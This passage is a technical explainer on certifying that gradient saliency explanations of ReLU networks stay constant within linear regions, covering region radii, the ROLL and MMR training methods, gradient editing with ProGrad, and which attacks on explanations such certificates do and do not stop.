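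However, the unit vectors need not all be in memory at once. One can compute the L2 norm of a gradient by processing the vectors in small batches and keeping a running sum of squares for each neuron. The real obstacle is time, because each photograph needs 268,204 passes through the network. A random sample of the unit vectors would be much faster to process, and Lee and colleagues use one in training, where an estimate of the gradient's size is good enough. A sample cannot give a certificate, because a neuron may have a steep slope in a direction that the sample missed.

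They therefore measured how much the gradient changes in a much larger neighbourhood. For each of 1,024 test photographs, this neighbourhood contained all images within an L-infinity distance of 8/256, or about eight brightness steps per pixel. At each point they took the gradient of the correct class's logit and summed the absolute differences from the original gradient. They estimated the average difference from 8,000 random points. To search for the largest difference, they used a genetic algorithm, which needs no derivatives, because the derivative of a piecewise constant gradient is zero or undefined. The algorithm starts with 4,800 random images in the neighbourhood and, in each of 30 rounds, keeps the quarter that changed the gradient most and replaces the rest with random mixtures of the survivors.

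With ordinary training, the median of the average difference was 777, and the median of the largest difference found was 1,118. These are sums over 268,203 derivatives, so they aren't by themselves a measure of how different two saliency maps look. But random points gave about 70% of the change that the search found, so the original gradient is a poor approximation of the gradients elsewhere in the ball. The predicted label changed for only 42 of the 1,024 photographs at the point the search found.

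This sampling took up to 144,000 gradients for the genetic algorithm and 8,000 for the random points. Each gradient needs a forward and a backward pass, so the total is up to about 300,000 passes per photograph. By this rough count, the certificate would have needed about as much computation, but the certified ball would almost certainly have been far smaller than the neighbourhood they searched.

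### Why the radii are so small

The radius is a minimum over all hidden neurons. If 1,200 borders lie at random distances between 0 and 1 from a point, a typical border is 0.5 away, but the nearest is on average about 1/1,200 away. A network can therefore have a tiny radius even when almost all its neurons are far from switching.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, turned this idea into a theorem about networks with random weights. Their intuition is that, before training, a neuron's value doesn't swing up and down often along a straight line through the input space, so it crosses zero only a few times. Each neuron then adds a roughly constant number of borders per unit of length, so the number of regions along a segment is proportional to the number of neurons N, rather than growing exponentially with depth as it can in worst-case constructions.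 They also prove that the average L2 distance from a random point to the nearest border is at least a constant times 1/N.

Their theorem covers only networks before training, but they also measured the distance while training fully connected networks on MNIST. They used 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance as the data. The average distance rose and then fell, staying roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. Points from the training or test set gave similar results, so the data do not lie in unusually large regions.

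For 1,200 neurons, this range is 0.0003 to 0.00125. The median of 0.0006 that Lee and colleagues found lies inside it, assuming both groups used pixel values between 0 and 1.

The spread of their radii also fits this picture. If many borders lie scattered independently around a point, the distance to the nearest one approximately follows an exponential distribution, whose 25th percentile is 0.415 times the median and whose 75th percentile is twice the median. The L1 radii for MNIST have ratios of 0.415 and 2.0. The L2 radii are heavily rounded but have similar ratios, 0.5 and 2.2. An exponential distribution with a median of 0.0006 has a mean of about 0.00087, which is close to 1/1,200. This agrees with Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, which *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) summarizes as showing that the constant stays near 1 throughout training.

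If the rule holds more widely, doubling the number of neurons halves the radius. The residual network for Caltech-256 applies the ReLU about 4 million times to each photograph, so its typical radius would be about 0.00000025, a few times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1. This is a rough extrapolation from small fully connected networks, but the radius would have to be many thousands of times larger for the certificate to cover a single brightness step.

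### Narrow regions that reach far

A region can have a small radius and still extend far from the test image. Zhang and Wu trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST and examined the regions around 1,000 test images. For each of the ten classes, they found the point in the region where the network gave that class the highest probability. They then measured the L2 distance from the test image to the farthest of these points. In networks trained without batch normalisation, which rescales neurons' values during training, this distance averaged between 24 and 26. The pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the distance is 12 to 13 on the usual scale of 0 to 1, where opposite corners of the space of images are 28 apart.

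The regions are therefore extremely narrow in some directions and very long in others. A ball has to fit the narrowest direction, so it leaves out nearly all the inputs that have the same gradient. For a particular altered image outside the ball, one can run the network on it and compare its activation pattern with the original image's. If the patterns match, the gradient is the same at both images and, because the region is convex, at every weighted average of the two.

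Long regions can also cross the boundaries between classes. In the plain network that Zhang and Wu trained with a small learning rate, the region of a test image contained points from 8.8 of the ten classes on average, compared with 1.1 when the learning rate was ten times as large. Both networks were about 98% accurate, so networks with similar accuracy can have very different regions.

The radius is also pessimistic if the gradients on the two sides of a border are nearly the same. Zhang and Wu tested this by moving up to 0.2 away from test images, in directions in which the logits' local linear functions stay constant. In the regions they passed through, the gradient of the difference between the two highest logits had a very similar direction to the original one. So on a small MNIST network, the explanation can stay almost the same well beyond the certified ball. They warn that this similarity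 falls quickly as networks get deeper, which fits the large changes in the Caltech-256 network.

### What changes the size of regions

Training a network without batch normalisation may give larger certificates. In Zhang and Wu's experiments, batch normalisation gave the narrowest regions, measured by the largest ball that fits anywhere inside. It also cut the average reach from about 24 to 7.6 at the smaller learning rate. *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (2026) analyses how batch normalisation refines the regions around the data during training.

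The training objective also affects the number of regions. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, counted the regions in a flat slice through three images from different classes. On MNIST, an ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions in the slice and an accuracy of 88%. SimCLR, which learns from altered copies of images without using labels, had 4,297 regions and an accuracy of 84%. On pictures of clothing, the classifier had 78,178 regions and SimCLR had 8,080. These counts don't measure the radii of the regions, but they suggest that ordinary classifiers divide the space more finely than they need to for a similar accuracy.

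Very long training might enlarge the radii. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) cites a finding by Humayun and colleagues that, late in training, regions move away from the data points towards the boundary between classes. Its own measurements show that training redistributes the borders in a way that depends strongly on class. Hanin and Rolnick stopped after 20 passes through the training data, as did Lee and colleagues on MNIST, so neither experiment would have revealed such a late effect.

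*Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (2026) proves that moving the neurons' borders closer to the data increases the number of regions there. It proposes this as a training objective because more regions let a network fit more complicated functions. A certificate based on a single region would have a smaller radius in such a network, and so would cover even less.

### Which networks qualify

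The method works for any network built from affine layers and piecewise linear activations. Convolutions are affine. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) proves that almost every input has a ball around it on which the network is affine, and extends the proof to convolutional networks by writing convolutions as multiplication by a structured matrix. Average pooling, which replaces a patch of numbers by their mean, is also affine. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, and the sum of two affine functions is affine. Batch normalisation is affine once training is over, because it then rescales each neuron by fixed numbers.

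For the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to 0, the only change is that the frozen copy uses that constant in place of 0. An activation with more than one kink adds more borders. ReLU6, for example, caps the output at 6, so each neuron has two borders to check. Under Hanin and Rolnick's theorem, the density of borders grows in proportion to the number of kinks.

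Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in a patch, is possible but adds work. If zᵢ is the largest of n numbers, it must stay at least as large as each of the others, which adds n − 1 inequalities, zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ 0. The distance to each border is (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖_q, where gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients of zᵢ and zⱼ. A 3 × 3 patch adds eight borders, each of which can reduce the radius. Lee and colleagues recommend average pooling or convolutions with larger steps instead, and they replaced the max-pooling layer in their Caltech-256 network for this reason.

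Standard transformers, the architecture behind current large language models, do not qualify. Several of their components break the premise:

- **GELU.** This activation, which *What comes after transformers?* (2024) defines as x times the cumulative normal distribution at x, is a smooth curve. Its slope changes continuously, so there is generally no ball on which the gradient is constant.
- **Softmax attention.** Each position in a sequence takes a weighted average over other positions. The weights, in the notation of *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024), are exp(sⱼ) divided by the sum of all such exponentials. The scores sⱼ are themselves products of two quantities that both depend on the input, so they would not be affine even without the exponentials.
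- **Layer normalisation.** This step divides a vector by its own standard deviation. Doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged, which is not how an affine function behaves. Batch normalisation avoids the problem after training because its divisor no longer depends on the input.

Going back to ReLU would not make transformers piecewise linear, because even the original transformer had attention and layer normalisation. It used ReLU in its feed-forward layers, and later models such as GPT-2 switched to GELU, as *A Flexible Template for Edge Generative AI with High-Accuracy Accelerated Softmax & GELU* (2024) recounts. In their transformer experiments, Pérez-Corral and colleagues record activation patterns only inside the ReLU feed-forward layers and leave attention out of their analysis. One could compute a region radius for such a layer alone, but it would cover changes to the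 layer's input, not to the text or image that the user supplies.

Zhang and Wu suggest replacing a smooth activation with a piecewise linear approximation. The certificate then holds for the approximate network. Extending it to the original network would also require a bound on the difference between the two networks' gradients. Because the original gradient is not constant, the result would only limit how much the explanation can change.

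## Training networks to have larger linear regions

In an ordinarily trained MNIST network, the median certificate covers little more than one brightness step in one pixel. The certified radius depends on the network's weights, so training can enlarge it. Lee and colleagues do this with ROLL (robust local linearity). Croce and colleagues also enlarge the linear regions, using their maximum margin regularizer (MMR), but to certify predictions.

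### From the radius to a trainable penalty

Training normally minimises a loss that measures how badly the network predicts the labels. The obvious way to get larger regions is to subtract a multiple of the radius at each training input:

loss − λ min |z| / ‖g‖₂.

As before, z and g are a hidden neuron's value and gradient. The number λ sets how much the radius counts.

Lee and colleagues found this objective too rigid to optimise well. The minimum depends on only one neuron per input, so a training step pushes only one border away, even if others are almost as close. The ratio also grows without limit as g shrinks towards zero.

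They get rid of the ratio by rescaling. If we divide a neuron's weights and constant by some positive number and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number, the network computes exactly the same function. So unless a neuron is exactly 0 at some training input, we can rescale it until |z| is at least 1 at all of them. The ratio |z| / ‖g‖₂ is then at least 1 / ‖g‖₂, and keeping the gradients small is enough to keep the borders away. Lee and colleagues therefore penalise ‖g‖₂², which is smoother than the reciprocal, and replace the strict condition |z| ≥ 1 with a hinge, a term that is zero when the condition holds and grows steadily when it fails. The penalty for one neuron is

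‖g‖₂² + C max(0, 1 − |z|),

where C sets the weight of the hinge. At first they applied only the largest penalty among the neurons, but this still trained one neuron at a time. The final version averages over the neurons with the highest penalties, and in their best MNIST networks it averaged over all of them.

The formula closely resembles that of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary as far as possible from the training points. Both minimise a squared weight norm plus a hinge. A support vector machine requires each point to be on the correct side of the boundary, whereas ROLL only requires it to be far from the border, on either side. ROLL's penalty therefore doesn't use labels, as in the variants of support vector machines that learn from unlabelled data.

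In the two-input network at (1, 1), every neuron has an absolute value of at least 1, so the hinge is zero. The neuron u₁ has the gradient (3, 4) and a penalty of 25. The other four have penalties of 5, 10, 2 and 5, so the average is 9.4.

With the relaxation, training could lower the penalty without enlarging any region. Suppose we divide the weights and constant of u₁ by 10 and multiply its outgoing weight by 10. The function and all the radii stay the same, but with C = 1 the penalty for u₁ drops from 25 to 0.25 + 0.9 = 1.15. The reported radii are still sound because Lee and colleagues computed them with the exact methods, whose results don't change under this kind of rescaling.

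### Estimating the penalty from a few pixels

The hinge needs only the neurons' values, which one forward pass provides. The squared gradient norm is a sum of D squared derivatives, one per input feature. We can estimate it by picking a feature at random and multiplying its squared derivative by D. For u₁ this gives 2 × 9 = 18 or 2 × 16 = 32, which average to the exact value, 25. The estimate is unbiased because the penalty uses the squared norm. Taking square roots before averaging would give about 4.95 instead of 5. The estimate also requires averaging over all neurons, because we would need their exact penalties to pick out the worst ones.

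With k sampled features, the frozen copy of the network needs k + 1 inputs instead of D + 1. On MNIST, Lee and colleagues sampled three of the 784 pixels. An ordinary training step took 0.0013 seconds, a step with the full penalty took 0.027, and a step with the estimate took 0.003. The estimate gave accuracy and L2 radii comparable to those from the full penalty, so the extra computation for ROLL is modest, at least for small networks.

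### The gain from ROLL

Lee and colleagues selected two networks for each task, one about as accurate as the ordinary network and one about a percentage point worse.

| Data | Training | Accuracy | Median L1 radius | Median L2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | ordinary | 98% | 0.0053 | 0.0006 |
| MNIST digits | ROLL | 98% | 0.0530 | 0.0092 |
| MNIST digits | ROLL | 97% | 0.1593 | 0.0297 |
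| Japanese vowels | ordinary | 98% | 0.000177 | 0.000061 |
| Japanese vowels | ROLL | 98% | 0.000562 | 0.000207 |
| Japanese vowels | ROLL | 97% | 0.002898 | 0.001249 |

On MNIST, the L1 radius grew tenfold at equal accuracy and thirtyfold with a one-point loss of accuracy. Although the penalty targets the L2 radius, both radii grew, and ranking the test images by either one gives almost the same order.

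In the 98% network, the median L1 certificate now covers a total change of 13 brightness steps, spread over the pixels in any way. In the 97% network, the median L2 certificate covers a one-step change in each of 57 pixels. This is a real improvement because the certificates now cover a great many images that someone could store. But changing all 784 pixels by one step still moves the image 3.7 times as far as the median L2 radius.

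The vowel figures are probably a little flattering, because Lee and colleagues chose the settings on the test recordings.

For the Caltech-256 photographs, they trained with the estimate, using 120 sampled inputs per colour channel. They couldn't compute certificates, so they compared the networks using the same search for large gradient changes as before. The median of the largest change found fell from 1,118 to 1,047, and the median of the average change fell from 777 to 732, both about 6%. The largest change for the worst photograph fell more, from 5,474 to 3,883. Accuracy was nearly the same (80.8% against 80.7%).

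A network with uniformly smaller gradients would also score better on this measure, even if its saliency maps changed just as much in relative terms. The Caltech-256 result is therefore weak evidence that ROLL works on large networks, and it provides no guarantee for any photograph.

### MMR: larger regions for certified predictions

MMR penalises a training input if it is too close to the border of its region or to a change of label:

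max(0, 1 − r / γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d / γ_D).

Here r is the region radius and d is the distance at which the label would change if the local linear function held everywhere. To calculate d, Croce and colleagues take the true class's logit minus another class's logit, divide by the dual norm of the difference between their gradients, and use the smallest result over the other classes. If the network misclassifies the input, d is negative, so the penalty is positive. γ_B and γ_D are targets for r and d, and raising either distance past its target does not reduce the MMR penalty further.

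Unlike ROLL, MMR keeps the ratio |z| / ‖g‖ and works with any dual norm. To avoid training one neuron at a time, it averages over the nearest borders and gradually includes fewer of them as training proceeds.

To test whether penalising r helps keep the label stable, Croce and colleagues also trained networks with only the second term. They estimated the average L2 change needed to alter the label, using a certification method for the lower bound and an attack for the upper bound. The lower bound was higher with both terms in all six comparisons. For a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, it was 0.69 with both terms and 0.35 with only the second. For a ten-layer network on pictures of clothing, it was 0.68 with both terms and 0.13 with only the second.

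The upper bounds did not follow this pattern. On MNIST, both one-layer networks had an upper bound of 1.69, and on clothing, the one-layer network without the region term had a higher upper bound than the one with it (1.30 against 0.85). The region term seems to help more with proving robustness than with increasing it.

Larger linear regions make certification easier because they leave fewer neurons that might switch within the ball. An exact solver has to consider both states of each such neuron, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. Croce and colleagues gave a solver at most two minutes for each of 1,000 MNIST images. For an ordinary convolutional network, it ran for almost 2,000 minutes in total, so it hit the limit on nearly every image, and it certified almost none. For networks trained with MMR, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the images.

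All of these figures concern predictions. A lower bound of 0.69 means that the label stays the same up to that distance on average, but the gradient may change many times within that distance, so the bound is not comparable with ROLL's 0.0297. MMR enlarges the radius that certifies a gradient explanation, so it would presumably improve those certificates too, but Croce and colleagues did not set out to measure this.

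### What larger regions cost

The most visible drawback is lower accuracy. With MMR for the L-infinity norm, the test error of a convolutional network rose from 0.9% to 1.7% on MNIST, from 9.5% to 14.5% on clothing images, and from 24.6% to 34.6% on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Larger regions don't explain all of this increase, because MMR also pushes the decision boundary away from the data points. When MMR was compared with and without its region term, the full penalty gave the higher error in five of six cases, by at most 1.4 percentage points. But Croce and colleagues chose those pairs to have similar errors, so the gap could be larger elsewhere. A stronger ROLL penalty also gave larger radii and lower accuracy.

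Larger regions also make the function coarser. The 10,000 MNIST test images occupied 10,000 complete linear regions in the ordinary network, 9,986 in the 98% ROLL network and 8,523 in the 97% one. Images that shared a region always had the same label in the 98% network, but some regions in the 97% network contained different digits that look alike, such as a 1 and a 7.

The network can still label such a pair correctly, since a linear function can take different values at different images. But each logit has the same gradient at both images, so the saliency map for "7" is identical whether the image shows a 7 or a 1. In the extreme case, a purely linear model has an infinite radius and gives every input the same explanation. So some of the stability comes from explanations that are less specific to the input.

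A stable explanation can also be uninformative. When Lee and colleagues trained a small network on points in the plane, ROLL produced a central region where the gradient was zero. This region let the gradient change direction smoothly between the two sides, but the explanation for any input inside it gives every feature zero importance.

Still, a good classifier doesn't always need many regions around its data. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) followed networks long after they had fitted their training data, including a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a residual network on larger photographs. There, the late move of borders away from the data took place without any penalty on regions, and the predictions became more robust. Patel and Montúfar replicated similar experiments and derived an approximate formula for the density of borders near the data. They add a little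 random noise to the neurons' constants. Each neuron that can influence the output then contributes

‖g‖₂ × ρ(z),

averaged over the data and the noise, where ρ is a bell curve that peaks where the neuron is about to switch. A neuron therefore adds most to the density when its gradient is large and its value is close to zero, which are the two things that ROLL penalises. This makes it more plausible that ROLL thins out the borders around the data in general and doesn't just move the nearest one. The density is an average over inputs, however, and does not certify any particular explanation.

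### Does the retrained network explain the original one?

Suppose a bank uses an ordinary network whose gradient explanations are too unstable to show to customers. The bank then trains a second network with ROLL, and this network is equally accurate and has much larger certificates. Can the bank use the second network to explain the first one's decisions?

High accuracy does not guarantee that two networks have similar gradients. Two networks that are each 98% accurate can disagree on up to 4% of inputs, and even networks that agree on every label can have different gradients. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that, for any classifier with two classes, there is another with the same label at every input and arbitrarily different gradients everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin zone around the decision boundary. For example, if a positive score means approval,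 we can replace the score within the approved area with any other positive function without changing any decision. The theorem shows that such differences are possible but not how different two networks usually are.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the practical version of this "decision-basis multiplicity", where two models perform about equally well and predict the same class for an input but rely on different features. The paper measures it by the share of the most important features that the two models' attribution maps have in common. The bank could do the same for its two networks, although a low overlap would be hard to interpret because the first network's maps are unstable.

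The straightforward solution is to use the ROLL network for the decisions as well. The certified gradient is then the gradient of the model that makes the decisions, but the bank has to accept any loss of accuracy. Retraining doesn't help explain why the original network rejected someone last year.

### Other ways to train for stable explanations

Most other training methods are designed to make the gradient change less, without requiring it to be constant. These methods can improve explanations well beyond the nearest border, but they usually provide no certificate.

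Adversarial training is the best-known method, but it can make explanation maps less stable relative to changes in the logits. To reduce this instability, Bhusal et al. (2026) blur the network's feature maps with a Gaussian filter after the first convolutional or residual block. For plain gradients on images of clothing, the blur lowered the instability score from 13.12 to 11.77, which is still worse than the 11.03 of ordinary training. Accuracy on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, was 96.3% with ordinary training, 70.8% with adversarial training and 66.6% with the blur added. These losses are far larger than the one point ROLL lost on MNIST.

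They also showed maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 with maps from the ordinary networks and 3.14 with maps from the blurred ones. On unaltered images from the two collections used in this study, the ordinary networks were about ten points more accurate, so cleaner maps can apparently raise people's trust in a less accurate model.

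The method yields no certificate. Bhusal and colleagues prove a bound on how fast the gradient can change, but only for a single-layer model. The bound also uses the second derivative of the activation function, which does not exist at the kink of a ReLU. The blur is affine, so one could in principle compute region radii for their networks, but they measured stability by adding noise.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer a theory of why adversarial training produces sparse maps, in which few pixels stand out. They analyse a method closely related to adversarial training with L-infinity perturbations, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the network grow and the perturbations shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks approach an optimal classifier that keeps the average L1 norm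 of its gradient small, balanced against a measure of complexity. Penalising this norm, the dual of L-infinity, tends to push small gradient entries to zero. The result concerns the size of the output's gradient, whereas ROLL penalises the gradients of the hidden neurons, which determine where the borders between linear regions lie. A sparse gradient can still change abruptly at the next border, so the theory does not certify that the gradient is stable.

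A different approach is to reduce the network's curvature, the rate at which its gradient changes. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) derives bounds on how much an explanation can change and uses them to motivate three remedies: weight decay (which keeps the weights small), smoothed activation functions, and a direct penalty on curvature. The explanation can still change within these bounds, and the region certificate doesn't apply to networks with smoothed activations.

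People often look only at the few most important features. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* that low curvature is not enough to keep these in place, because a tiny change in the gradient can swap two features of almost equal importance. Their method, R2ET, also widens the gap between the top features and the rest. When they attacked the rankings directly in a network that compares two MNIST images, 59% of the top 50 pixels stayed in the top 50 after ordinary training and 86% after R2ET. On a table of bank customers, however, R2ET kept 80% of the top eight features, slightly less than ordinary training (83%), while a version without the curvature term kept all of them.

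Despite the title, Chen and colleagues do not report a certified radius for any input. One of their theorems bounds the number of steps a particular attack needs before it either swaps two features or stops without success, and another is statistical. The overlap figures come from attacks, so a better attack could lower them.

However, training for stable explanations can produce certificates. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) trained with interval bounds on the gradient and obtained certified explanations on all six of their datasets.

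### Editing a network so that its gradients meet conditions

Penalties encourage a property but do not guarantee it. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) introduces ProGrad, a method that changes a trained network's weights so that its gradients at chosen inputs are guaranteed to satisfy given linear conditions.

The gradient is hard to constrain because it is a product of weights from different layers, and because changing the weights can also switch neurons on or off. The basic version of ProGrad changes only one layer's weights, together with the constants of all layers, so the gradient is a linear function of the unknowns. It also requires every neuron to keep its original state at the chosen input, which adds one linear inequality per neuron. A linear program then finds the smallest change to the network that satisfies all the constraints. This method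 may miss solutions in which some neurons switch, but any solution it finds is valid.

The two-input network has gradient (6, 8) at (1, 1), so it violates a requirement that both features matter equally there. Only u₁ feeds the output at this point, so the gradient is twice the sum of the weights of z₁ and z₂, which are (2, 1) and (1, 3). Changing the weights of z₁ to (2.5, 0.5) makes the gradient (7, 7). All five neurons keep their values at (1, 1), so the pattern is unchanged and the condition holds.

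Tao and Thakur tested ProGrad on a 152-layer residual network and 100 noisy photographs that the network misclassified. They required the network's Grad-CAM maps for these photographs, which are coarse heat maps based on gradients at a late layer, to match the maps for the clean versions to within 0.01. ProGrad met every condition in 22 minutes, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3% to 78.1%. Three fine-tuning methods that encourage matching maps each met less than 7% of the conditions. ProGrad also made a small language model's word attributions match those of a larger model on all 100 sentences tested.

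The guarantee covers only a finite list of inputs, not the balls around them. For a plain gradient in a ReLU network, we can use the usual distance formula afterwards to compute a ball around each input where the gradient stays constant. In the edited two-input network, the gradient is (7, 7) throughout the L2 ball of radius 0.202 around (1, 1). In a large network the radius would probably be tiny, because solutions to linear programs tend to lie at the edge of what the inequalities allow, which here is a border of the linear region.

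One could also choose a radius r in advance and require |z| ≥ r‖g‖_q for every hidden neuron. If only the first layer's weights and the constants can change, the problem is still a linear program for the L1 and L-infinity norms, but it is much larger and might have no solution. Tao and Thakur leave guarantees for whole sets of inputs to future work.

They also warn that someone could use ProGrad to tamper with a network's explanations. A lender could edit a model so that a protected feature has zero gradient for every applicant an auditor is likely to check. The gradients at those inputs would be correct for the edited model, but the model could still rely on the feature for other applicants.

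## What a constant explanation protects against

An attacker can manipulate a model's explanations by changing the model, as when a lender edits it so that a protected feature seems irrelevant, or by changing only the input. Noppel and Wressnegger's 2024 survey classifies such attacks by what the attacker can change and what the attacker wants, and it gives linear regions as an example of a guarantee. Within the certified ball, this guarantee completely rules out one kind of attack, but it doesn't protect against some others and even helps one of them.

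### A guarantee around one input

Researchers use "robustness" for many different properties of explanations, so Noppel and Wressnegger build their definitions from two parts. The first part specifies which pairs of inputs to compare, for example all pairs with the same label or all pairs within a distance δ. The second part requires the two explanations to be equal, to differ by at most a fixed amount, or to differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs. A definition can apply to comparisons between one input x and its neighbours, or to every pair in the input space.

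For any distance δ smaller than the region radius, the region certificate guarantees that x and all inputs within δ of it have equal explanations. Equality is the strictest of the three conditions, so the other two also hold. The certificate guarantees slightly more than the definition requires, because the definition treats two explanations as equal if one is a positive multiple of the other, such as (6, 8) and (3, 4).

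A useful certificate needs a radius that depends on the input. If a single radius δ worked for every input, we could get from any input to any other in steps shorter than δ without changing the explanation, so all inputs would share one explanation.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to change the explanation but keep the label, as Ghorbani and colleagues did when they moved the focus of a saliency map from a truck to a cloud. The certificate rules out such attacks inside the ball, whether the attacker wants a particular map or just a different one, because the gradient cannot change there.

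The certificate also covers attackers who control only some of the features, such as the pixels in one patch of an image. The safe distance can be larger for them because the distance formula then uses only the gradient entries of the features they control. At (1, 1) in the two-input network, an attacker who controls only x₁ must change it by at least 1/3 to switch a neuron, while the L2 radius for changes to both features is 0.2.

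Without special training, the ball is so small that the certificate mostly protects against attacks that don't matter. Ghorbani and colleagues changed pixels by up to 8 brightness steps, while the median certificate for an ordinary MNIST network covers a change of one step in a single pixel.

Other attackers want to change the label and keep the explanation, so that an analyst who checks the explanation notices nothing. Suppose the two-input network approves an application when f is above 1.5. It approves (1, 1), where f is 2, and rejects (1, 0.9), where f is 1.2. The two inputs are 0.1 apart, well inside the L2 ball, and the gradient is (6, 8) at both. The certificate does not block this attack, and it guarantees the unchanged explanation the attacker wants. Noppel and Wressnegger make this point about all of their robustness definitions.

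With several classes, many systems explain the logit of whichever class the network predicts. Each logit has a constant gradient within the region, but when the label changes, the system switches to another logit, so the displayed explanation can jump. The jump might alert the analyst, but a saliency map that shows absolute values can hide it. Suppose the network has one logit f for approval and another, 3 − f, for rejection. It still approves when f is above 1.5, and the two gradients are (6, 8) and (−6, −8), which look the same on such a map.

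Noppel and Wressnegger consider requiring explanations to change noticeably whenever the label changes, but point out that this would help attackers who want to change both. The region certificate is a partial defence against those attackers. Inside the ball, they may be able to change the label but not the gradient of any logit, so they can alter the displayed explanation only by making the system explain a different class.

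A certificate applies to one fixed set of weights, so it does not protect against tampering with the model. A new certificate for the tampered network would be correct, but it would only prove that this network has a constant gradient near the input. Noppel and Wressnegger describe networks that behave normally until a trigger pattern appears in the input, and then produce an inverted explanation. Adding a visible trigger would usually move the input far outside the certified ball. An attacker who controls the whole system can also let a biased model make the decisions while showing explanations of an unbiased one, whose certificates could be both valid and large.

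### Region radius and decision distance

Whether the label is also safe inside the ball depends on the two distances that MMR is designed to enlarge: the region radius r, and the distance d at which the label would change if the local linear function held everywhere. Croce and colleagues prove the following:

- If r ≤ d, the label cannot change inside the ball, so r is a lower bound on the decision distance.
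- If d ≤ r, then d is the exact decision distance. The network really is linear throughout the ball, so no closer change of label can exist.

At (1, 1), f is 0.5 above the threshold and its gradient has an L2 norm of 10, so d is 0.05. The label therefore cannot change within a distance of 0.05, but it can change beyond that, even though the gradient stays constant up to the region radius of 0.2.

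The input (2, 2) lies in the same linear region, but there f is 16 and the decision distance d is 1.45. The first neuron to switch is z₃, at a distance of 0.707. Within that distance, neither the gradient nor the label can change. As a certificate for the label, the region radius is only about half as large as it could be.

In ordinary networks, the border of the linear region is almost always closer to the input than the decision boundary is. Croce and colleagues counted the test images for which they could find the exact L2 distance to the decision boundary in this way. For fully connected networks, the share was 0.02% on MNIST, at most 0.37% on pictures of clothing and at most 1.12% on German traffic signs. For ordinarily trained convolutional networks, it was 0.00% on all three. So the certificate for a gradient explanation nearly always covers the label too, and an attacker must then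 leave the certified ball to change the label.

A linear region can extend beyond the certified ball. In one of Zhang and Wu's networks, a typical region contained inputs from most of the ten predicted classes. So even when both the label and the explanation are certified inside a tiny ball, many inputs outside it can have a different label and exactly the same gradients.

Training for larger linear regions can bring the decision border inside the ball. With MMR, the share of traffic signs with an exact decision distance rose to 99.97% for a network with one hidden layer and 94.86% for one with ten. On MNIST the share stayed at 0.2% or less, and for convolutional networks below 0.1%. In the one-layer traffic-sign network, the average decision distance was 0.69, compared with at most 0.57 after ordinary training. MMR made the labels harder to change, but for almost every sign, the smallest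 change to the input that changes the label now leaves all the gradients the same.

The exact distances can also be used to test how well attacks measure robustness. For 18.5% of the traffic signs, the change found by a well-known attack was at least 10% larger than necessary, and in the worst case it was 235% larger. Anyone who relied on that attack would have overestimated the decision distance for those signs.

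The smaller of r and d is a certified radius for both the gradient and the label. In a one-layer MMR network on MNIST, it averaged 0.22 in the L2 norm, counting only changes that keep pixel values between 0 and 1. This is about the size of a two-step brightness change in every pixel. It is much larger than the median radius of 0.03 in the more strongly trained ROLL network, although the two networks had different architectures. For someone who needs only a stable label, a dedicated certification method is a better choice, and one gave the earlier lower bound of 0.69 for the same MMR network.

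Beyond the certified ball, a more stable label does not necessarily come with a more stable explanation. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of adversarial training, which raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 35%. They then attacked the explanations by trying to make one image's map resemble another's. The attack removed about 40% of the difference between the maps in the ordinary network and 38% in the most robust one, so adversarial training barely changed its relative effect. The remaining difference was almost twice as large in the most robust network because the difference before the attack was also almost twice as large. They also designed a training method that made explanations easier to manipulate without changing the robustness of the labels.

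### Stable explanations can be poor ones

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, point out that the most stable explanation possible is one that gives the same scores for every input, whatever the model does. They therefore also measure how well an explanation e(x) predicts changes in the output. If I is a random change that we subtract from the input, the infidelity is the average of

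(I·e(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))².

As long as x − I stays in the same linear region as x, the constant gradient predicts the change in output exactly, so its infidelity is zero. Inside the ball, the gradient is therefore both stable and faithful by this measure.

The conflict appears when someone uses the gradient to answer questions about larger changes, such as the common question of how much the features contribute compared with an input of all zeros. In the two-input network, going from (1, 1) to (0, 0) lowers the output from 2 to 0, while the gradient predicts a fall of 6 + 8 = 14. The gradient is correct as a local slope, but it greatly overstates the features' combined contribution to the output.

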